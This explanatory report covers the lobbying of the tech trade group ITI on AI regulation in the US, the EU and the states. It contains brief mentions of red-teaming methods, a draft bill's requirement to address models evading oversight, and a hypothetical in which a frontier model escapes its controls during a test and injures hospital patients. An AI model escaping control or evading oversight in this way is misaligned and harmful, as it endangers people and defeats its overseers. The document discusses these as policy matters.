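# The Information Technology Industry Council under Jason Oxman: positions on AI policy

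## What ITI is and how it tries to influence AI policy

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies, based in Washington. Its members pay it to lobby governments in the United States and abroad for the policies they prefer. It was founded in 1916, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), and Jason Oxman has been its president and chief executive since 2019. By November 2023, AI had become a priority for nearly all of ITI's members, according to Oxman's submission to a Senate forum on AI, *Written Statement of Jason Oxman* (2023).

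### The members

Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that ITI has 80 member companies, working at every layer of what the industry calls the AI stack, the chain of products that an AI service depends on (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). ITI divides the stack into five layers: infrastructure (chips, data centres and energy); data; the development and running of models; applications; and governance, security and trust, which cuts across the other four. Its members include chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, application developers and frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

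Flynn named OpenAI, Google, Intel and Microsoft as members, and cited the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC as an example of members' investment in training workers. In March, Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) also named Nvidia, Amazon and Apple. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, quit in September 2026 over ITI's opposition to three bills on chip exports. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia were still members at the time. Flynn's count of 80 members predates Anthropic's departure.

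In Washington, ITI talks mostly about American leadership in AI, but it also represents companies from other countries. Its entry in the EU's transparency register, which LobbyFacts' *ITI* page reproduces, mentions member companies from Europe, Asia and North America, and staff in India, China, Brazil and South Korea as well as the United States and Europe.

### Oxman's part in it

Oxman came to ITI as a career association executive with a background in communications law. CEO Update's *Jason Oxman, Information Technology Industry Council* reports that he spent seven years as chief executive of ETA, the payments technology trade association, which had 500 member companies. Before that, he held a senior post at the Consumer Technology Association and, earlier, worked on broadband policy at the Federal Communications Commission. At ETA, as at ITI, his job was to represent competing companies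 to regulators.

According to a biography that the Indian technology association Nasscom published for a 2025 forum, Oxman chairs the Association Coalition for AI, a project of the American Society of Association Executives. The coalition deals with how associations adopt and use AI, so chairing it gives him standing among other lobby groups more than influence over AI law. The biography also lists him as a board member of the American National Standards Institute, the private body that coordinates voluntary technical standards in the United States. The board seat is more relevant to AI policy because ITI regularly asks governments to rely on such standards.

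The third post is on the board of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists "ITIC", the name in ITI's web address, among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, alongside Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. These ties are a reason not to treat ITIF and ITI as independent sources when they agree on AI policy.

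### Money and lobbyists

ITI's members pay dues. The consulting firm Accenture paid $250,000 for the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships*. Of the associations on that list, only the Business Roundtable, a club of chief executives, received more. ITI told Accenture that about 18 per cent of the money, $43,750, went on lobbying, compared with 30 per cent at TechNet, another technology association, and 40 per cent at the US Chamber of Commerce. By its own accounting, then, ITI spends most of its dues on work that does not count as lobbying, a category whose limits are discussed below.

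US law requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report every quarter on their spending, the issues they raised and the officials they approached. ITI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists nine lobbyists, including Flynn, and 14 issue areas, including immigration and commercial space. Oxman, the chief executive, is not listed, most likely because the law exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying.

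The trade section of that report is the most specific, listing 15 bills, most of them about export controls, chips or critical minerals. Other sections mention AI in general phrases such as "issues related to artificial intelligence", but the report lists no bill that would set safety rules for AI models. This is weak evidence about where the effort went, since filers have some freedom in how they describe their work. The focus on chips does fit that quarter, when several chip bills were moving through committee in Congress.

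ITI also hires outside lobbyists. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that the Washington firm took on ITI as a client for work on AI, export controls, tax and cybersecurity from 15 February 2025, less than a month after President Trump returned to office. Its team for ITI included former aides to the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Saxby Chambliss and to Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House.

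ITI opened a Brussels office in October 2017. Its register entry on LobbyFacts, dated February 2024, lists EU lobbying costs of €600,000 to €699,999 for the year to November 2023, with 12 people doing the equivalent of six full-time jobs. Oxman has held passes to the European Parliament in several years. LobbyFacts also counts 61 meetings since late 2014 between ITI and European commissioners, their close advisers or directors-general, though it warns that some appear twice. AI was on the agenda of three meetings in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the EU AI Act, and of another in January 2024, when the text was close to final.

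ITI's largest members can reach policymakers without it. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day* (2026) puts federal lobbying spending by 11 large technology and AI companies and their leading trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years before. A company of that size can now lobby for its particular interests itself and leave to ITI the requests that carry more weight when many companies make them together.

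### The institutions ITI addresses

Three of the bodies that recur in ITI's requests are part of the US Department of Commerce. The *Lobbying Report* lists the department as a lobbying contact under ten of its 14 issue areas.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical guidance, but it has no general power to regulate companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system.

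The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models and works on standards for AI security. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Flynn asked Congress to increase its funding and "codify" it in statute, which would make it harder for a later administration to rename or close.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad and to whom. Of the three, it matters most to makers of AI chips, because they cannot ship a chip that requires an export licence until BIS grants one.

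In the United States, both Congress and the 50 states can make laws about AI, and a company that operates nationwide must obey all of them. Congress can displace state laws with a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption, or it can set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules. The choice matters because states began regulating AI before Congress did. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, wrote in *Generative Influence* (2026) that as of early 2026 Congress had not regulated AI "in any meaningful way". The group also criticises a 2025 executive order in which President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI. A president has no general power to cancel state laws by order, however, so companies that want one national rule need Congress to pass it.

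### Four channels, and what each can do

ITI makes most of its public case through letters to officials, comments on proposed rules, testimony and public statements.

A letter is the quickest of these. ITI can send one within days of an event, directly to the person making the decision. On 4 March 2026 it wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026) reported the letter the same day. Such coverage is part of a letter's value, since it shows other officials and ITI's own members where the association stands. In early September ITI asked the armed services committees of both chambers to drop the three chip bills from the annual defence bill. But officials don't have to answer a letter or act on it, and the Pentagon delivered its formal decisions against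 Anthropic the day after ITI wrote to Hegseth.

Comments on proposed rules are slower but have more legal force. When a US agency wants to make a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft, accept written comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can throw out the final rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A well-documented comment can therefore change a rule by persuading the agency's staff or by making them worry about a lawsuit. Congress exempted export controls from this procedure, so BIS may issue a rule first and invite comments afterwards, or not at all. ITI therefore has no legal right to be consulted on those rules, which probably helps to explain why Flynn pressed for "stakeholder engagement" on measures that involve both trade and national security.

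Testifying requires an invitation from a committee, so it is partly a measure of access. Testimony suits detailed requests, and Flynn used the June hearing to back more than a dozen bills by number, from funding for power lines to faster export licensing. He also criticised the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track the AI chips they export. His testimony supplies information missing from the lobbying disclosures, because lobbyists have to list the bills they worked on but not whether they supported or opposed them. ITI's second-quarter report gives only the Chip Security Act's title, so outsiders can learn that ITI opposed it only from Flynn's testimony.

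ITI can choose the timing and subject of its public statements instead of reacting to someone else's draft. On 7 December, it announced a proposed federal framework for frontier AI safety, aimed at the incoming Congress (ITI, 2026). Such a statement is nonbinding but can give legislators a starting point.

ITI also files amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, which offer arguments in someone else's case. In March 2026 it joined TechNet and two other associations in filing a brief, under the name Industry Trade Associations (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. ITI also meets officials in private. Those conversations may well matter more than anything it publishes, but outsiders can usually see only a date and a subject line.

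US disclosure law does not count committee testimony, comments filed in a public proceeding or material published for a general audience as lobbying contacts. Of the four channels, only the letters ordinarily count. ITI's lobbying total is therefore a poor measure of how much it spends to influence policy.

### What competitors can agree on

ITI's members are rivals who pay voluntarily and can leave, so a position that seriously hurts one of them may cost ITI dues and weaken its claim to speak for the industry. This probably pushes ITI towards requests that every member can accept: predictable rules, consultation, better-funded agencies, and the same standards in every country. That is an inference from the incentives, not ITI's own account, but much of what ITI publishes fits it. In the Industry Trade Associations brief, the four groups argued that the government had skipped the procedures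 Congress laid down, a complaint any federal contractor could share. They expressly declined to defend Anthropic's contract terms or to judge any particular AI safety restriction.

The idea of the stack serves the same purpose. Flynn argued that a regulation on AI models would change how cloud companies allocate computing power, which would in turn affect the market for chips. If so, a rule aimed at one group of members concerns all of them, and they can agree on a common position more easily. The argument has some truth in it, but it can be made against almost any rule, and it doesn't distinguish large knock-on effects from trivial ones.

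Agreement among ITI's members broke down over chip exports. Flynn cited an industry figure that about three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023 were outside the country, so chipmakers have a stake in open markets. A lab such as Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese labs that want the same chips. Anthropic supported all three export bills that ITI was trying to block. ITI's spokesperson told Axios that opposing the bills was the "broad consensus position" of the membership, which allows for some dissent. Commercial interests can't fully explain the split, though, because OpenAI and Google also train frontier models and Axios still counted both as members.

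Members that build AI models and members that deploy them have a similar but less visible conflict, because a legal duty that one group avoids often falls to the other. In 2023 Oxman asked Congress to divide those duties "proportionately". Both groups can support that wording until someone has to decide each group's share.

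## How ITI says AI should be regulated: by use, by role and through shared standards

When Oxman asked Congress to divide duties "proportionately", he was restating principles ITI had begun publishing before he arrived. The first set came out in October 2017 under his predecessor, Dean Garfield, after member companies spent a year on it. Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017) reported that ITI wanted governments to look at their existing policy tools and "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes". ITI also opposed one-size-fits-all rules and wanted each law to fit the application it covered, according to Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*.

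The second idea became the core of ITI's later work. ITI's *Global AI Policy Recommendations* of 2021 called it a risk-based approach, which means identifying and reducing risks in the context of a specific use. In comments to NIST that September, ITI (2021) gave the example of a type of neural network that can stop a camera drone from hitting things or help someone identify and watch particular groups of people. A rule about the network itself would treat both uses alike.

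In *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems*, ITI (2022) applied the same reasoning to disclosure. It said legislators should aim transparency rules at high-risk uses rather than at algorithms in general. It also said that only the deployer, the organisation that decides what the system is for and puts it into operation, should have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. ITI argued that the developer, which builds the model, can't foresee every use, so it asked only that the developer's terms of sale not forbid disclosure.

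ITI followed this with a 2023 guide to foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build into their products), an AI Accountability Framework in 2024 and a paper on AI agents in November 2025. Cate Burgan's article on the 2024 framework in the trade publication MeriTalk lists seven baseline practices, including assessing risks throughout development, testing frontier models for vulnerabilities before release, passing information along the supply chain and appointing AI risk officers. ITI presented these as things companies already do, so its larger members would probably have to change little to follow them.

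The framework also introduced "auditability", which ITI uses in the narrow sense of an organisation keeping documentation of its risk assessments. These records allow an outside check only if someone outside the organisation has the right to see them.

### Oxman's three steps

Oxman set out the scheme most compactly in his statement to the Senate forum in November 2023. His first step was to regulate high-risk uses and avoid labelling whole classes of technology or whole sectors as high-risk. As a baseline, he defined high-risk uses as those where the outcome of an AI system's decision could cause harm or materially affect a person's access to goods and services. He also included other matters that pose a significant risk to fundamental human, civil and constitutional rights.

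That is broad, because almost any decision has some "potential to cause harm". A spam filter, for example, could hide a message from a doctor. Someone has to specify how likely and how serious the harm must be, and Oxman did not.

Oxman was more specific about critical infrastructure, recommending that Congress cover only AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. This wording closely follows the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. But two years before Oxman's recommendation, in October 2021, ITI had signed ZPP's *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021), in which ten associations complained that "safety component" was open to interpretation and shouldn't by itself make a system high-risk.

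The second step was to look for gaps in existing law. Congress would start with how companies were using the NIST AI RMF, then check which statutes already covered the remaining risks, and write new law only where none did. Oxman's examples of laws that might already apply included copyright law, the Federal Trade Commission Act, product liability and civil rights law. He also pointed to guidance from US banking regulators on how banks should manage the risks of their financial models. He wanted to avoid two regulators making conflicting demands about the same product, which is a real risk. But a legislature can also spend years on a review, and the delay does no harm to companies that prefer the current rules.

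The third step was to split responsibility by what each party controls. The developer selects the training data and tests the model, so it should manage "model-level risks" and document what the model can and can't do. The deployer knows what the model will be used for and often deals with the customer, so it should assess the risks of that use. Oxman acknowledged that deployers will often need documentation and tools from the developer to do this.

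### A hospital buys a triage system

Oxman mentioned hospitals as deployers but did not work through an example. Suppose an emergency department buys software that uses patients' symptoms and vital signs to rank them by urgency, and the vendor built it on another company's foundation model. This is a high-risk use under Oxman's definition, whichever model the software uses, because a wrong ranking could kill someone.

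The model's developer would test it and write down where it fails. In comments to NIST on generative AI, ITI (2024) suggested that a deployer might also need information about the training data, how the developer dealt with bias in it, the model's intended uses, and the metrics behind any claims about capability. If the developer tested medical answers only on adult cases, the hospital needs to know that before using the software to rank children.

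The hospital would judge whether the system suits its own patients. It would compare the rankings with those of its triage nurses, since ITI argued in 2022 that AI should be measured against the human process it replaces, which also has errors and biases. It would also decide who can overrule the software, keep checking the results and tell patients that AI plays a part. ITI's transparency principles also support people's right to clear information about decisions that harm their fundamental rights, and their right to challenge those decisions.

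The vendor's responsibilities are less clear. ITI calls such a company an integrator and said in 2024 that integrators "also have a role to play", but it did not list their duties as it did for developers and deployers. The vendor may well know the most about the risks, because it chose the clinical task and adapted the model to it. The roles can also overlap. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that deployers may fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. A hospital that did this would take on part of the developer's job.

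Existing law already covers much of this case. If the software counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review it before sale, and the manufacturer must report adverse events. Federal health privacy law protects the patients' records, and an injured patient can sue under product liability law. Oxman cited Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for discrimination, but it covers employment, so a patient alleging discrimination would need Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.

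But the FDA's duties would fall mainly on the vendor, and the foundation model's developer sells a general-purpose product. The hospital and the vendor would depend largely on contracts to get information from the developer. In April 2022 ITI (2022) told NIST that buyers of off-the-shelf models may not understand the models' true performance or "be able to audit themselves". In Europe, ITI has asked for a legal remedy. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement that ITI signed, called for a formal mechanism for passing necessary information from model developers to deployers. Oxman's Senate statement, from the same month, did not ask Congress for one.

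### When the harm starts in the model

The scheme suits the triage case because the hospital is easy to identify and wants the system to work. It works less well when someone asks a general-purpose model to find a flaw in a company's software and write code to exploit it. ITI defines the deployer as whoever decides the purpose. If the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it himself, he is the deployer, and he won't file a risk assessment. If he uses the developer's own chatbot, the developer is arguably also the deployer. Classifying the use in advance doesn't help much either, because a security team might make the same request to fix its own software.

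ITI's principles only partly address the risk of cyberattacks. Oxman assigned model-level risks to developers, but he also wrote that government's role "should be limited to addressing critical risks in specific use cases". Together, these positions would make developers responsible for the cyberattack risk without a new law requiring them to act.

ITI's 2024 papers moved some way from this. ITI recommended testing frontier models before release and asked NIST for standards to help determine a system's risk level, giving a frontier model as an example. It described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail by feeding it malicious prompts, extracting its training data, or altering it so that it behaves maliciously. It also asked NIST to say that the amount of red-teaming should depend on the system's risk. For a general-purpose model this is partly circular, since developers find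 out the risk by testing.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. ITI warned that this would make red-teaming "de facto mandatory" for those developers and asked for guidance flexible enough to change with the field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Developers can evidently assess at least some dangers without knowing who will use a model. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent frontier models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own safety frameworks. This weakens the argument that developers know too little about eventual uses to have legal duties. The argument remains strong for ordinary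 errors that depend on local conditions, such as a bad triage ranking.

Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, objected to self-regulation when ITI published its first principles. "It's letting the fox guard the henhouse," he said, according to Associations Now. Nobody could enforce the rules against a company that ignored them, and the public might learn less than it would from a regulator. Lin's objection applies with more force to the cyberattack case than to the hospital case, where the FDA provides oversight. Legislators also can't assume that the next company in the chain will add the missing safeguards. The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) described safety requirements for third parties that deploy models through a developer's interface as "almost nonexistent".

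ITI's fullest reply to this kind of criticism is in a filing to a commission of jurists drafting an AI bill for Brazil's Senate. ITI (2022) argued that detailed technical requirements would soon be out of date, and that organisations are best placed to assess their own risks and test their own controls. But it accepted some binding law, and proposed an accountability clause requiring organisations to adopt suitable measures to reduce risk and keep them up to date. It said these measures should be demonstrable and verifiable.

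A regulator could use such a clause against a developer that had done nothing, but would struggle against one whose measures looked adequate on paper, unless the regulator also had the power and staff to run its own tests.

### What ITI asked of NIST

Most of ITI's members sell in many countries and would prefer to build one process for managing risk. ITI therefore asks governments to rely on voluntary international standards, above all those from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. ITI repeatedly makes this request in its comments on the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST developed between 2021 and January 2023.

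In 2021 ITI warned NIST against treating trustworthiness as a "proxy for risk management", because that might sideline security and privacy. It wanted a method for rating the risk of a particular use, but not a government list of high-risk uses. It also asked NIST to leave governance, including the make-up of design teams and how people could seek redress, out of the first version.

By 2022 ITI had drafts to comment on, and its requests became more concrete. It wanted a separate "Respond" function for incidents, like the one in NIST's cybersecurity framework. It asked NIST to distinguish systems that affect people from those that, for example, analyse weather data for another machine. It also wanted NIST to recognise that the developer of a general-purpose model has less control over its effects than the deployer, and to state that a risk is not necessarily high because nobody can measure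 it.

In some of these requests, ITI also asked for more caution. It wanted companies to consider a system's foreseeable misuse as well as its intended purpose, and it wanted documentation to rank alongside accuracy and reliability.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It has no Respond function, and incident response stayed under Manage. ITI had asked NIST to state that failure to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high. NIST did so, but added that it doesn't imply that the risk is low either. As ITI had requested, NIST also included a discussion of human baselines and published a roadmap for further work and tables that map its terms to international standards.

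NIST was hearing from many organisations at once, so none of this shows that ITI caused the changes. ITI itself said only that NIST had incorporated "some of our prior feedback" in the second draft. It seems to have got less than it wanted on rating risk, since it was still asking for guidelines on risk thresholds in February 2024. By then, however, it had changed its mind about governance. It called the Govern function "particularly useful" and wanted NIST to keep it in the companion guide to generative AI.

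For that guide, ITI asked NIST to identify the risks unique to generative AI and the outcomes organisations should aim for. NIST lists ITI among those who commented on the draft in June 2024, alongside OpenAI, Microsoft and critics of the industry such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The final version appeared that July with 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions, according to an unsigned online guide titled *NIST*. One of the 12 is that generative AI makes cyberattacks easier to carry out, which is the kind of harm that fits ITI's division of roles least well. The guidance is voluntary, like the framework it accompanies.

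ITI's own comments help to show a weakness in its preference for "industry-driven" standards. When it argued for easier visas for foreign experts, it told NIST that attending standards meetings takes "significant investment in travel and time". The same requirements keep out small companies and public-interest groups. When a legislature leaves the details to these committees, it probably gives more say to organisations that can afford to send people, many of which are ITI members.

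### What ITI asked of the EU

The EU AI Act also began by regulating according to use. The 2021 joint letter welcomed that approach but said the Commission had drawn the categories too widely and put too much of the burden on suppliers. During the final negotiations in November 2023, ITI and five other associations objected to a newer proposal to single out general-purpose models that were "highly capable" or had "high impact".

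The table sets the requests in those two documents against the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| What ITI and its co-signatories asked for | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI, without general "statistical methods" | A definition close to the OECD's, with no list of techniques |
| "Best efforts" on training data, in place of "complete" and "free of any errors" | Data free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
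| Trade-secret protection for source code | Access for authorities on a reasoned request, if other checks prove insufficient |
| A second look at "task allocation" at work as a high-risk use | Still high-risk when it depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits |
| No classification of general-purpose models by capability | A special category for models with "systemic risk", based on capability |
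| A mechanism for giving deployers information about models | A duty on model developers to document their models for companies that build on them |
| No new copyright duties | A copyright policy and a public summary of training data |

The definition is the easiest item to trace to ITI, because ITI quoted its proposed wording to the Brazilian jurists. It had asked the EU to move closer to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU did. That is still poor evidence of ITI's influence, because the OECD's definition was already widely known. ITI also pressed for reliance on international standards in its own filing to the Commission, which it described to NIST in 2021. The adopted Act gives special legal weight to European standards and lets the Commission write its own specifications if those standards fall short.

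The EU departs most from ITI's approach on capability. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, regardless of who deploys it. These duties cover the cyberattack case. The associations had objected that such criteria were "not clearly linked to the level of risk". That objection has merit, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. But a regulator can check a computing threshold before release, when nobody yet knows how people will use the model.

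The details went into a code of practice. The associations had asked for a "co-regulatory process" that would let companies and outside experts inform the rules, and the EU's method was broadly similar. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

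Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that "model providers obtained important concessions" in the final code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Some of those providers belong to ITI but can also lobby for themselves, so his remark is weak evidence of what ITI achieved.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would give companies until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). In April 2026 ITI signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which backed fixed deadlines and a ban on AI "nudification" tools. The signatories also wanted a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, including for new systems, and no requirement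 to register systems that aren't high-risk in the EU database.

ITI got the fixed deadlines, but Parliament and the member states had accepted them before the statement came out. The amendment, which included the nudification ban, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The consultancy iason (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, 2 August 2028.

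The Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the capability test that ITI opposed, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them against new models since August 2026. Because of the delay, the rules for high-risk uses, which are closer to the kind of regulation ITI says it wants, won't apply until the end of 2027.

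## One federal law in place of state laws

ITI had a single AI law to debate in Europe, but in the United States, states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI. ITI's main request there is for one federal law in place of state laws. It adopted this position gradually and was at first less explicit about it than other trade associations.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The idea fit the priorities of many lawmakers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race", and according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, he and many others in Congress treated beating China as a top priority. Under Cruz's version of the moratorium, states could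 apply for part of a $500 million AI fund, but those that took the money would have to pause enforcement of their AI laws.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected endorsements of this provision. The Consumer Technology Association called the moratorium "essential", and the US Chamber of Commerce strongly supported it. In its published passage, ITI backed the $500 million, which it described as money for AI infrastructure, and asked for "a predictable national framework", but didn't mention the moratorium.

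The committee had shortened ITI's statement, so the wording is weak evidence that ITI had doubts. Any doubts made little practical difference, because ITI urged senators to "prioritize the AI provision", which included the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

By October ITI was asking for preemption outright. Responding to a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for comments on reforming AI regulation, it called for a single risk-based federal standard that would displace state rules. Smith (2025), in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*, reported that ITI blamed more than 1,000 state bills introduced that year for "regulatory fragmentation" and rising costs. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, because most never become law and a company has to comply only with those that do, though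 it may well pay lawyers to track the rest.

In the filing, ITI also complained about federal rules, including guidance on managing the risks of models, which it considered outdated. In 2023 Oxman had cited banking regulators' guidance on that subject as an example of existing rules that might make new ones unnecessary. If ITI meant the same guidance, it now wanted to change some of the rules it had told Congress to rely on.

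On 10 December 2025, Oxman himself urged President Trump and Congress to establish a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that "businesses of every size" wouldn't have to deal with "fifty different regulatory regimes", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). The next day Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to "check the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws and told officials to draft recommendations for Congress. The order committed Trump to ITI's cause, but only Congress could enact the framework Oxman had asked for.

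### What the White House and the House proposed

The recommendations came out on 20 March 2026. Bonner, Aqua and Tate (2026), in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*, list the kinds of state law that the White House wanted Congress to displace, including laws that regulate AI development and laws that burden people's use of AI for otherwise lawful activity. The White House also objected to laws that penalise developers when a third party uses their models to break the law.

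This last item fits ITI's view that developers can't foresee every use of a model. But it would also protect the developer in the cyberattack case, where nobody else can add safeguards. The White House did want to leave states some powers. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* mentions laws against fraud, protections for children and consumers, zoning for AI infrastructure, and rules on a state's own use of AI.

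In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft to get comments before introducing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

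In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Private auditors would check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

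Oxman presented the draft as a way to "win the AI race", according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), a news digest. The phrase suggests approval but doesn't show what he thought of the audits. NetChoice, another technology trade group, supported the effort in general but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

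The draft was an awkward bargain for ITI because it paired preemption with duties on developers of frontier models regardless of use, the kind of regulation ITI had resisted in Europe. States would keep their power to regulate uses of AI, which ITI thinks regulation should target. A company that screens job applicants with AI in 20 states would still have to follow all 20 states' rules on doing so.

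In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it kept the audits and transparency reports. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) excludes some dangers from its definition of risk. One exclusion covers information already available in similar form elsewhere, and another covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model "materially" contributed. Both limit a developer's responsibility for what happens downstream, a concern ITI has raised since its comments to NIST.

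### One incident, three deadlines

The argument for preemption depends on how much trouble the differences between state laws cause. The rules for reporting serious safety incidents are a good test because their deadlines are easy to compare.

Suppose a large developer discovers on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its frontier models escaped its controls during a test and disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring several patients. If this meets every law's definition of a reportable incident, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the developer 15 days to report it, until 16 March. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), gives it 72 hours, until Thursday morning.

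Like California's SB 53, the June draft would have given developers 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if the risk was imminent. If the model was still active in the hospital's network and threatening lives, the developer would have had to report by Tuesday morning. SB 53's 24-hour rule requires the developer to alert a suitable public authority.

A developer could meet every reporting deadline by following the strictest ones, reporting within 24 hours when lives are in danger and within 72 hours otherwise.

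A developer would still have some duplicate work, since it might have to send separate reports to different offices, with different information in each. Definitions could also differ. If one law's deadline runs from when the developer discovers a problem and another's from when it concludes that the problem is reportable, its lawyers have to establish both dates. A report written in three days may also need correcting later. These costs are small, though, for a company with revenue above $500 million. California can also reduce them without preemption, because SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

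The June draft would have ended the duplication and simplified reporting for companies by replacing the state rules with a single federal one. Developers would have reported incidents to CAISI, and state attorneys general could have opted in to receive the reports. But for an incident with no imminent danger, developers would have had 15 days to report, five times as long as New York's 72 hours.

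ITI has a better case on audits. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, that requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal draft would have required two a year. If Illinois refused to accept the federal auditors' work, a developer would have to pay for separate state and federal audits of the same model. More states with their own audit rules would add to the duplication.

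So far, however, the state laws are fairly similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier provisions closely track those of California, New York and Illinois. Fortune's commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) disputes the patchwork argument, arguing that state laws already work as national standards in practice. A developer that builds one compliance process for the strictest state can use it everywhere.

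Oxman's point about "businesses of every size" doesn't fit the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on very large developers. It better fits state laws on the use of AI, since a small employer may have no legal department and no influence over the software it buys. The June draft would have left most of those laws in place.

### A permanent CAISI

A week after the draft appeared, Flynn asked the Senate Banking Committee for a permanent, better-funded CAISI. He said this would build on the "constructive" executive order Trump signed on 2 June, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. He didn't mention state laws, but that doesn't show ITI had changed its mind, since the hearing was about innovation and affordability, and the Banking Committee isn't the obvious place to settle preemption.

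CAISI needs the legal protection that Flynn asked for. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft act would have formally authorised CAISI, along with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. According to Roll Call, it would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government rates, which matters because CAISI competes with AI labs for staff.

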